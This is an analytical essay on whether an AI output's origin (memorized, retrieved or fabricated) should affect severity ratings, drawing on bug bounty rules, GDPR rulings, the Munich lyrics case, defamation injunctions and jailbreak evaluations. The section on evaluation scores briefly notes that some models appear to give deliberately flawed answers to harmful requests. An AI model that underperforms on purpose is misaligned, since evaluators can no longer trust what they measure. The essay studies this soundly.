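For attacks that hijack a user's agent, OpenAI requires the behavior to be reproducible at least half the time. It doesn't apply this rule to recalled data. If it did, the result could depend on what counts as one attempt. The memorized passage that Hayes and colleagues drew from Pythia 12B appears in about 16% of samples, so it would fail if each sample counted as an attempt but just pass if each attempt consisted of four samples.

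Microsoft is the only one of the three to publish a severity scale for leaked training data. Microsoft calls the relevant category "inferential information disclosure", and a finding belongs there only if an attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. The rating then depends on how sensitive the data is:

| What the attacker learns | Confidential data | General data | Public data |
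|---|---|---|---|
| The content of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A missing detail of a partly known record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |

Microsoft gives no figure for sufficient accuracy, but requiring it would exclude most invented secrets without a special rule. Microsoft's example of reconstruction adds that the copy "would not have been possible without access to the model", so an email address that anyone could guess from its owner's name would not count, even if the model had memorized it. Luo and colleagues' control for cues has much the same effect.

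These ratings determine the payments in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*. Reconstructing a confidential training record would earn $1,250 to $4,000, depending on the quality of the report, and reconstructing a public one would earn nothing. But Microsoft asks people to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If a Copilot product recalls a private record from an OpenAI model's weights, the report may go to a program that doesn't list this kind of finding.

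The current Copilot rules exclude only one kind of hallucination by name, in which the model appears to run code but doesn't. The 2024 version also excluded hallucinations that "supposedly leak" the system message, so someone had to decide whether the text was real. Microsoft now excludes all attempts to obtain the system message, so whether the text is real no longer matters. A temporary program for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 was stricter about severity and paid for inferring training data only if the finding was rated at least "important", so reconstructing a general record would have earned nothing. The program also excluded output that was inaccurate, factually incorrect or offensive.

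Microsoft accepts reports about dangerous instructions under a different part of the scheme but gives them no severity rating. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the content must demonstrate information that is "not readily available publicly". A broader category covers output that "reveals or synthesizes" such information, so it includes both recalled procedures and ones the model composed. Similarly, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information anyone can easily find with a search engine, and Google's earlier rules excluded harmful answers that were already online.

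| Program | Sensitive training data | Invented secrets | Basis for severity or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, until October 2025 | In scope if not public | Out of scope | Probability and impact |
| Google, current | Not listed by name | Out of scope | Type of attack and product |
| OpenAI, safety program | Not listed, possible case by case | Not listed | Harm, with a reproducibility rule for some attacks |
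| Microsoft, Copilot | In scope if accurate enough | Mostly excluded by the accuracy condition | Sensitivity of the data |

### Leaks and falsehoods in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to false statements about people as well as true ones. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and European regulators have long held that such information need not be true. Leaks and falsehoods may breach different duties, however. If a chatbot discloses a private person's real address, the main issues are whether the company had a legal basis for using the address and whether it kept the address secure. If the chatbot falsely calls the person a criminal, the company may have breached the duty of accuracy in Article 5, which requires it to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data.

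Whether a model itself contains personal data was the subject of Opinion 28/2024 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. The Board answered in December 2024 that this has to be decided case by case. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

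- that someone can extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The Board thus made a legal status depend on extractability. It did not say what probability counts as insignificant, and it told authorities to assess how well a developer had tested its model against membership inference, reproduction of training text and similar attacks. Its position was stricter than that of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had argued five months earlier that large language models store no personal data.

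A record that would take billions of queries to obtain could pass the second part of the test even though the model's weights encode it. It might still fail the first part if the weights are public, since anyone could then compute probabilities and search for the record systematically. Accidental disclosures count too, which matters for cases like the Spanish engineer's, where nobody was trying to obtain a private number.

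Fabrications are mostly irrelevant to this test, because it concerns people whose data was used to develop the model. If a model generates a phone number from general patterns and the number happens to belong to somebody, that doesn't show that personal data can be extracted. A developer who argues that the number was fabricated would need evidence, and a comparison with records the model had never seen would be much better than just claiming that the model hallucinated. The person whose number it is may still have a complaint about the output itself.

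The Board's task force on ChatGPT had already taken a position on falsehoods in May 2024. It accepted that a system based on probabilities will sometimes make things up, but noted that users are likely to believe what the system writes about real people. The task force considered it useful to tell users that the output may be wrong, but not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy.

The best-known complaint about that duty concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, asking it to make OpenAI delete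 the output and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

noyb told reporters that it had searched newspaper archives for a case that ChatGPT might have confused with Holmen's, without finding an explanation. This makes a mix-up with a real criminal less likely, though it can't exclude one. The correct details are also weak evidence of recall. A Norwegian name makes a large Norwegian town a reasonable guess, and a family with three sons is hardly unusual. If ChatGPT guessed them, the whole answer was a fabrication that was partly true.

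The complaint does not depend on settling this, because it rests on the answer being false. But the answer's origin matters for the remedy noyb requested. If the weights contain no record of Holmen as a murderer, there is nothing specific to delete, and OpenAI could only make the model less likely to invent such a story again. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. No decision seems to have become public in the months after the complaint was filed.

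An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, concerned a smaller error, a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT kept giving for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but not correct the date alone. A database entry is easy to correct, but a model that has never stored a birthday may produce a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's.

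### Song lyrics in Munich

In copyright law, a faithful reproduction can create liability where a faulty one might not. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in its favor.

OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the output because their prompts cause it. The court disagreed on both points. It compared the lyrics in the training data with what ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts, and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

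The court drew the same inference that researchers draw from a long match with unpredictable text. It relied on length and complexity in general, and did not set a false-positive rate or compare the results with lyrics the models could not have seen. This omission hardly weakens the inference for a complete verse, but a control would matter more for a short, repetitive chorus or if a prompt had supplied some of the words.

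The court then held that memorization in the weights is itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though a model stores probabilities and not a readable text. The outputs were further reproductions. Lemley and Cooper explain why the first finding is the more far-reaching one. If a model contains a copy, creating the model can infringe copyright even if nobody ever asks it for the work, and so can downloading the model to another computer. If a model only contains information from which it can assemble the work in response to a particular prompt, the output may infringe while the model does not. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but reports having no clients in the area as of July 2026.)

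Some of ChatGPT's versions contained errors, but OpenAI still lost on the copyright claim because the court could recognize original elements of the lyrics that the model had recalled. GEMA also argued that attributing the altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights, which protect a person's reputation and identity under German law, but the court rejected that claim.

The judgment was not final when the court announced it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. Lemley and Cooper contrast the Munich decision with *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in which an English court found that same month that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. They note that US courts have rejected the idea that a model is automatically a derivative of everything it was trained on, but have not yet decided whether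 a model that memorized a work contains a copy of it.

### False accusations in Google's AI search

Plaintiffs in the German cases about false statements did not need to show what a model had memorized. *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports on a professor of neuroradiology who had headed a department at a hospital in Aachen. In late August 2026, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in its own words, was writing about him. According to its answers, he had sexually harassed his secretary, lost his job, received a suspended prison sentence and left with a six-figure payment.

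The events were real, but they concerned another former professor at the same institution. Nobody had ever accused, investigated or convicted the doctor. The articles AI Mode cited didn't mention his name. Google may therefore have retrieved a true story and fabricated only its connection to the doctor. An investigator who checked the events against the cited articles would have found support for most of the answer and might have missed the one detail that made it defamatory.

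The doctor asked Google to remove the answers, but in mid-September the company refused to act. On September 24 the Aachen Regional Court issued an injunction that forbids Google to repeat three versions of the text, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held Google directly responsible because a summary written by a search engine is a new statement, not just a display of what others have published. The judges added that Google could easily have found the error by checking the text after the doctor complained.

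The injunction is provisional. The court issued it urgently without hearing Google, which can still challenge it. The court relied on a May 2026 decision by the Munich Regional Court I, which ordered Google to stop associating two publishers with fraud and deceptive subscriptions. There, too, Google's AI had confused them with other companies. Google argued that users know AI can make mistakes and can check the links. The Munich court answered that the summary reads as a complete answer and carries no warning that it may be unreliable, and that the victims would otherwise have nobody to hold responsible. It also denied Google the protection that EU law gives to services that only pass on other people's content. Google announced an appeal, but the parties settled out of court, so no higher court has reviewed this reasoning.

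A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in a similar dispute in 2025, Fabbretti recounts. It ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. Warnings were important to the ruling, as the judge found that the journalist who received the answer had seen ChatGPT's notices about possible errors and had not believed the accusation. The summary in the Munich case had no such warning, so the results differ partly because of the facts, not only the law.

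None of these courts had to decide whether a model had recalled, retrieved or invented the accusation. The German judges considered whether the statement was false and whether Google had adopted it as its own. A falsehood memorized from an old web page would probably have led to the same injunction. The origin could still have affected what Google had to do next, because blocking three sentences does not prevent a system from making the same mix-up in other sentences.

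### What incident reports record

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such an incident within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died or critical infrastructure is affected. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, so the duty doesn't normally cover an ordinary chatbot.

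Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies it comes closest to addressing an output's origin. A report under the code should include a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, such as the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A company could explain there that its model had memorized a private letter, but the code does not require it to distinguish memorized content from invented content or to say how it reached its conclusion.

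The GDPR's rules on data breaches fit recalled data much better than invented data. A company must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach and state, where possible, how many people and records it affects. A fabrication has no record behind it, so a company that attributes a disclosure to hallucination may conclude that it has nothing to report, even if nobody has tested that explanation. Google told *El País* that hallucination might explain the Spanish engineer's case.

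The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the data, the model, and the system's task and output, among other things. The framework has no dedicated field for whether the model recalled or composed an output. A reporter could note this in the free-text description, but analysts could not then reliably count such cases across reports.

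When an incident report has no field for an output's origin, the wording of its title can suggest one. The OECD's entry on Meta's WhatsApp assistant calls the incident a leak and a privacy breach. Meta told *The Guardian* that the phone number the assistant gave was on a public website and had the same first five digits as the train company's customer-service number. The assistant could have recalled the number, looked it up, or started with familiar digits and filled in the rest wrongly. "Leak" fits recall or lookup better than it fits a wrong completion.

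The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and it depends on submissions from journalists, researchers and users. Its editors review each incident and add labels from several classification schemes. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies in their study. Most of the public incidents concerned harmful or false content, while companies' disclosure policies and academic research concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Many of the outputs in the database are thus the kind that the companies' bounty programs exclude.

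One of the database's classification schemes, developed at MIT, does take correctness into account. It has a category for false or misleading information, and its privacy category covers "leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". A real phone number therefore belongs in the privacy category whether the model memorized it or worked it out from cues, while a number that belongs to nobody would be false information. The Spanish engineer's number fits both categories because the answer wrongly gave it as the pharmacy's number, and it really belonged to a private person, whom the answer did not name.

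## Should an output's origin change its severity rating?

Google's earlier bounty rules accepted recalled secrets but excluded invented ones, while the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, regardless of what produced it. The two rules fit different views of what a severity rating should measure. Few people seem to have argued fully for any of these views, so parts of the arguments below are reconstructions.

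### The case that fabrication lowers severity

This argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A disclosure does harm only if the content is true, and a dangerous instruction only if it works.
2. Fabricated content is usually false.
3. A fabricated output is therefore usually harmless and deserves a lower rating than a recalled one.

For harmful instructions, Mei and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that hallucinated answers inflate the count of successful jailbreaks and divert researchers from real threats. But they define hallucination mostly by error, so their argument is about falsehood rather than origin. Luo and colleagues do address origin. They say that counting correct but cue-driven guesses as memorization inflates estimates of privacy risk. Neither paper discusses severity ratings, so applying the argument to incident reports is an inference from their work.

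Fabricated content is not always false. When the prompt contained strong cues, Luo and colleagues' models correctly completed some personal details that were not in their training data. A made-up phone number can also reach a real person even when it is the wrong number. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a country's well-formed phone numbers are in use. If a chatbot gives 1,000 users random well-formed numbers for a business and they all call, about 600 will reach a stranger.

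When a model fabricates an accusation, the falsehood itself causes the harm. ChatGPT's story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons could damage his private life if it spread in his home town, according to the complaint quoted by Fortune (2025). He was most scared that "someone could read this output and believe it is true" (Irish Legal News, *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*). The correct details about his town and children probably made the story more believable, so a wholly wrong answer might have done less harm. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) mentions other people whom ChatGPT has falsely accused of corruption or child abuse.

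Warning users that chatbots make mistakes may make some readers more careful, but it doesn't help a person whose neighbors ignore the warning. The complaint by noyb (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that output "may not always be accurate" and treats it as an admission that OpenAI can't meet the legal duty of accuracy.

A false answer can also harm readers who act on it. Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious phone number while looking for Facebook's customer support and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. The man had supplied the number himself, so the chatbot fabricated only the assurance. Wrong technical instructions can likewise injure people who follow them.

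The last objection is that even a useless answer to a request the model should have refused shows that the safeguard failed, and the next answer may be correct. A correct answer is a real possibility with strong models, which lose little accuracy under the best jailbreaks.

A defender of the argument can reply that these are separate harms with their own ratings. A company can rate the murder story as defamation, the scam as bad advice and the useless answer as a failed safeguard without treating an invented password as a leak. Mei and colleagues' own system, BabyBLUE, works somewhat like this. It checks technical answers against the facts but judges harassment by how toxic the text is, because a false insult can still hurt someone.

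The reply is good, but it gives up most of the original conclusion, since an incident can then be severe overall even if it rates low as a disclosure. That low rating also depends on the content being false. If a company already knows that a password doesn't work, learning that the model invented it adds no reassurance. An invented password that does work is as dangerous as a recalled one. Knowing the origin helps with the rating mainly when nobody can check the content, because an invented random string is almost certainly wrong.

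### The case that recall raises severity

The opposite argument looks ahead to what else may come out of the model:

1. The weights encode recalled text, so other people may get the same output until the developer filters it or retrains the model.
2. A model that has memorized one record may have memorized others from the same source.
3. A severity rating should reflect likely future disclosures as well as the one that someone reported.

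A recalled output therefore deserves a higher rating than an invented one. This conclusion is also an inference, although it is consistent with Microsoft's severity scale, which reserves its highest ratings for reconstructing confidential training data.

The strongest part of the argument for rating recall as more severe is that the model may have memorized other records too. If a chatbot recalls one customer's phone number from a leaked list, it may also have memorized the next customer's, so a tester has good reason to check. An invented number isn't evidence of other memorized records, but a chatbot that tends to invent numbers can affect even more people, because the victims don't have to appear in the training data.

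Recall is also a poor predictor of how often an output will recur. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than half of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 queries would almost certainly not extract that text. Fabrications can be frequent. A model with moderately strong preferences for certain digits could produce its most likely invented phone number about once in 1,500 answers. If users ask 10,000 relevant questions a month, that number will appear about seven times a month, while a memorized number with a probability of one in a million will appear about once in eight years.

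A common objection is that the text may already be public. In Gizmodo, Novak recalls that people once looked up each other's numbers and addresses in the phone book without concern. Bounty programs apply the same reasoning when they rate public data low or exclude it.

The usual reply is that a chatbot makes public information easier to find. Novak's old number was in a PDF of a public-records request, which a stranger would have had to find and read. A chatbot can also attach the number to something unrelated, which a phone book rarely does. Radar Digital reports that the Spanish engineer Fernando worries most about not knowing who may receive his number, and adds that such mistakes can link a person to services they have nothing to do with.

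But this reply applies to retrieval as much as to recall, and ChatGPT apparently found Novak's number by searching the web. Recall differs because a model that memorized a page may go on reproducing it after the website deletes it, when a search tool can no longer open it. If Gemini recalled Fernando's number from an old business listing, it revealed a number that an ordinary web search doesn't find.

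### The case for rating consequences

A third view is that severity should depend on whether the content is correct and on what harm it has done or could do. Fernando gets just as many calls whether Gemini recalled his number or made it up. On this view, origin matters when the company chooses a remedy and decides whom to inform.

Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor use similar reasoning. The first concerns a real phone number that Meta's assistant gave to a man looking for a train company, which is classified as an incident because of "the realized harm". *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) concerns an invented murder story and is classified the same way because the output led directly to harm. Neither explanation depends on what the model had memorized. This is only modest support, because software wrote both explanations, the OECD does not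 present them as its official views, and "incident" is not a severity rating. The idea that origin should guide the remedy instead is a reconstruction.

Most remedies depend on the output's origin. If a model recalled a private record, the developer can remove the record and its near-duplicates from the training data and train a new model. If a search tool found the record, the developer can stop the tool from using the page where it appeared. If the model made the content up, there is no record to remove, and the developer can only give the model better information or make it less likely to guess.

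An output filter can block a known string whether the model memorized it or made it up, so a company can act before it knows the cause. OpenAI told noyb that it could block false information. Linda Petrini, the AI safety researcher who commented on Fernando's case, says he can use his rights under the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. A filter could keep the number out of answers whether or not it was in the training data, while deleting a training record would help only if there is one.

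Origin also affects the duty to notify. Invented details may not count as a data breach, though someone may still need a correction.

Severity isn't completely independent of origin, however, because it includes likely future harm, and recall is some evidence of what else the model may output. Someone who rates outputs by their consequences can accept this and still give more weight to direct measurements. They would then give a low rating to a memorized record that practically never appears and a higher one to an invention that appears every day.

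A more basic objection is that storing someone's private letter or copyrighted song may be wrong even if nobody ever sees the output. The Munich court that ruled on ChatGPT's song lyrics took this position on copyright, holding that memorization itself was a reproduction. If so, origin is part of the harm and has to be considered before the company chooses a remedy.

### Four hypothetical reports

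The following four reports are invented, and none contains real data or a hazardous detail.

- **Phone number:** A user asks for a bakery's number and gets that of a private person, who then receives twenty calls. Nobody knows where the digits came from.
- **Credential:** A tester asks for a sample settings file and gets an access key. The company that issued the key confirms that it was genuine but says it canceled the key a year ago. The same key is in the model's training data.
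- **Song lyric:** A user asks for a song and gets two verses, both credited to the songwriter. One is word for word the songwriter's, and the model made up the other.
- **Technical procedure:** A model answers a request it should have refused with a ten-step procedure. An expert judges that it would work, and a thorough search of the training data finds nothing similar.

| Report | If fabrication lowers severity | If recall raises severity | If consequences decide |
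|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Low as a disclosure if invented, with the calls rated separately | Higher if recalled, so the rating has to wait | Based on the twenty calls |
| Credential | No reduction | Higher, because other keys may be stored | Low for this key |
| Song lyric | Lower for the invented verse | Higher for the copied verse | Depends on whether unlicensed copying counts as harm |
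| Technical procedure | Lower | No increase | High |

In the bakery case, rating the consequences is more practical because the company may never learn where the digits came from, and the calls need attention now. The result would be different if the user had instead asked for a named person's number and got the right one, since that person would be exposed even if the model had made a lucky guess.

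The canceled key is the best example in support of giving recall extra weight. It no longer works, but the file it came from may contain other keys that do. Someone who rates outputs by their consequences should count this as potential harm, so they would want the training data searched before settling on a low rating.

Whether a random key works is also very good evidence of its origin. Suppose a company has a million working keys, each made of 20 random digits and case-sensitive letters. The chance that an invented key matches one of them is far below one in a billion billion, so a random key that works was almost certainly recalled, retrieved or copied from the prompt. This doesn't hold for passwords people choose themselves, since many are easy to guess.

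For the lyric, public availability hardly matters, because being able to look up a hit song doesn't give a company the right to copy it. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine lyrics in its model and outputs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. The court also ordered OpenAI to pay compensation and disclose how much it had reproduced and earned.

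The court dismissed only the claim over misattributed lyrics, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) also notes. Only the copying had legal consequences in that case. One ruling doesn't settle the general question, and a songwriter might well mind an embarrassing invented verse more than an accurate copy.

Ratings based on origin do worst on technical procedures. If fabrication lowers the rating, a working procedure is rated as less severe because the model composed it, and the recall argument gives no reason to raise the rating. Yet the procedure may be more dangerous than a textbook passage, because the user might not have found it anywhere else. A defender of the fabrication argument could reply that it was meant only for false content, but then the rating depends on correctness rather than origin.

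### What evaluation scores leave out

Evaluators face a similar choice when they decide what counts as a successful jailbreak. Suppose three models each receive the same 100 requests that they should refuse. Model A answers 40 and gets 36 right. Model B also answers 40 but gets only 4 right. Model C answers just 4 and gets all of them right.

An evaluator who counts every non-refusal gives A and B the same score, although A produces nine times as many usable answers. B's score also wouldn't change if a new version answered the same 40 requests correctly. This makes the score much less useful to readers who want to know how much harm a model could do.

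If the evaluator counts only correct answers, B and C get the same score, although B complies ten times as often. B scores low only because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. If the developer improves B's knowledge without improving its refusals, B may come to behave like A.

For some requests, the quality of the answer does not matter. Wu and colleagues cite child sexual abuse material, instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, and threats against identifiable people. They acknowledge that their method, SEAV, may underestimate the risk in these cases because it treats a wrong answer as a failed jailbreak. They suggest counting any answer other than a refusal as a safety failure for such tasks, and they present SEAV as a complement to refusal tests.

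Evaluators who count correct answers must also decide how to treat partial ones. BabyBLUE's rules count incomplete code as a successful jailbreak if an attacker could still get something valuable from it, but SEAV counts a "minimally actionable" answer as a failure. Two evaluators can therefore both say they measure usable harm and still disagree about the same answer.

A model may also give a wrong answer despite having the correct information. Some models appear to give deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests, and SEAV can't distinguish these from accidental errors because it uses only the final answer. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge partly fill this gap, but they measure a model's knowledge rather than the answers it would give users.

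Evaluations of personal data involve a similar trade-off. In Luo and colleagues' study, the overall hit rate is a better measure of how often the model outputs a correct email address, while the much lower rate for prompts with few cues is a better measure of how often the model must have stored it. Anyone who reports only the lower rate as the privacy risk assumes that correct guesses do no harm.

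Neither kind of jailbreak score shows whether a model recalled its answers or composed them. This distinction matters less for severity than for what the developer does next. Removing a dangerous document from the training data may prevent a model from reciting it, but the model may still be able to work out the procedure from general knowledge.

### When nobody knows the origin

A report can support a severity rating without explaining where the output came from. In Fernando's case, it could record that chatbots gave a private person's number as the contact for several businesses, that he received at least eight calls and messages, and that Gemini Flash was responsible in most of the cases he could trace. It could add that purely random digits are very unlikely and that recall, retrieval and a tendency to choose certain digits all remain possible. The evidence doesn't support calling the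 incident a leak or a hallucination, but the report could name the evidence that would decide between these explanations, such as the search logs from the original conversations.

Fernando told Pérez Colomé that as the messages became more frequent, he began to find it very strange that the AI should be hallucinating. Models can also repeat their fabrications, though his suspicion is natural. A report can include his reasoning as long as it doesn't present it as a finding.

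Mistaking an output's origin can cause harm in either direction. If a company treats recalled data as invented, it may block one phone number and leave the rest of a customer list in the model. It may also fail to notify people who could have protected themselves. If it treats invented data as recalled, it may worry people with warnings about a leak that never happened, and its engineers may spend weeks looking for a record that doesn't exist while the model keeps fabricating data.

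Which mistake is worse depends on the decision at hand. Let q be the probability that the model recalled the output, M the cost of missing a real case of recall, and F the cost of a false alarm. Ordinary expected-cost reasoning favors acting as if the output was recalled when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M).

Suppose a tester finds what looks like a working access key, and missing a real one would do 20 times as much harm as a needless check. It then makes sense to have the issuer check the key if the probability of recall is above 1/21, or about 5%. A public claim that a company trained its model on stolen letters needs a higher probability of recall, above 80% if a false claim would do four times as much harm as staying silent about a true one.

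Researchers who study memorization usually set a strict standard because they consider a false claim worse than a missed case. That makes sense for a published finding, but a company that waited for the same proof before checking a key could leave an account open for months. If the probability of recall is 30%, the company should have the key checked at once and say publicly only that it doesn't yet know where the string came from.
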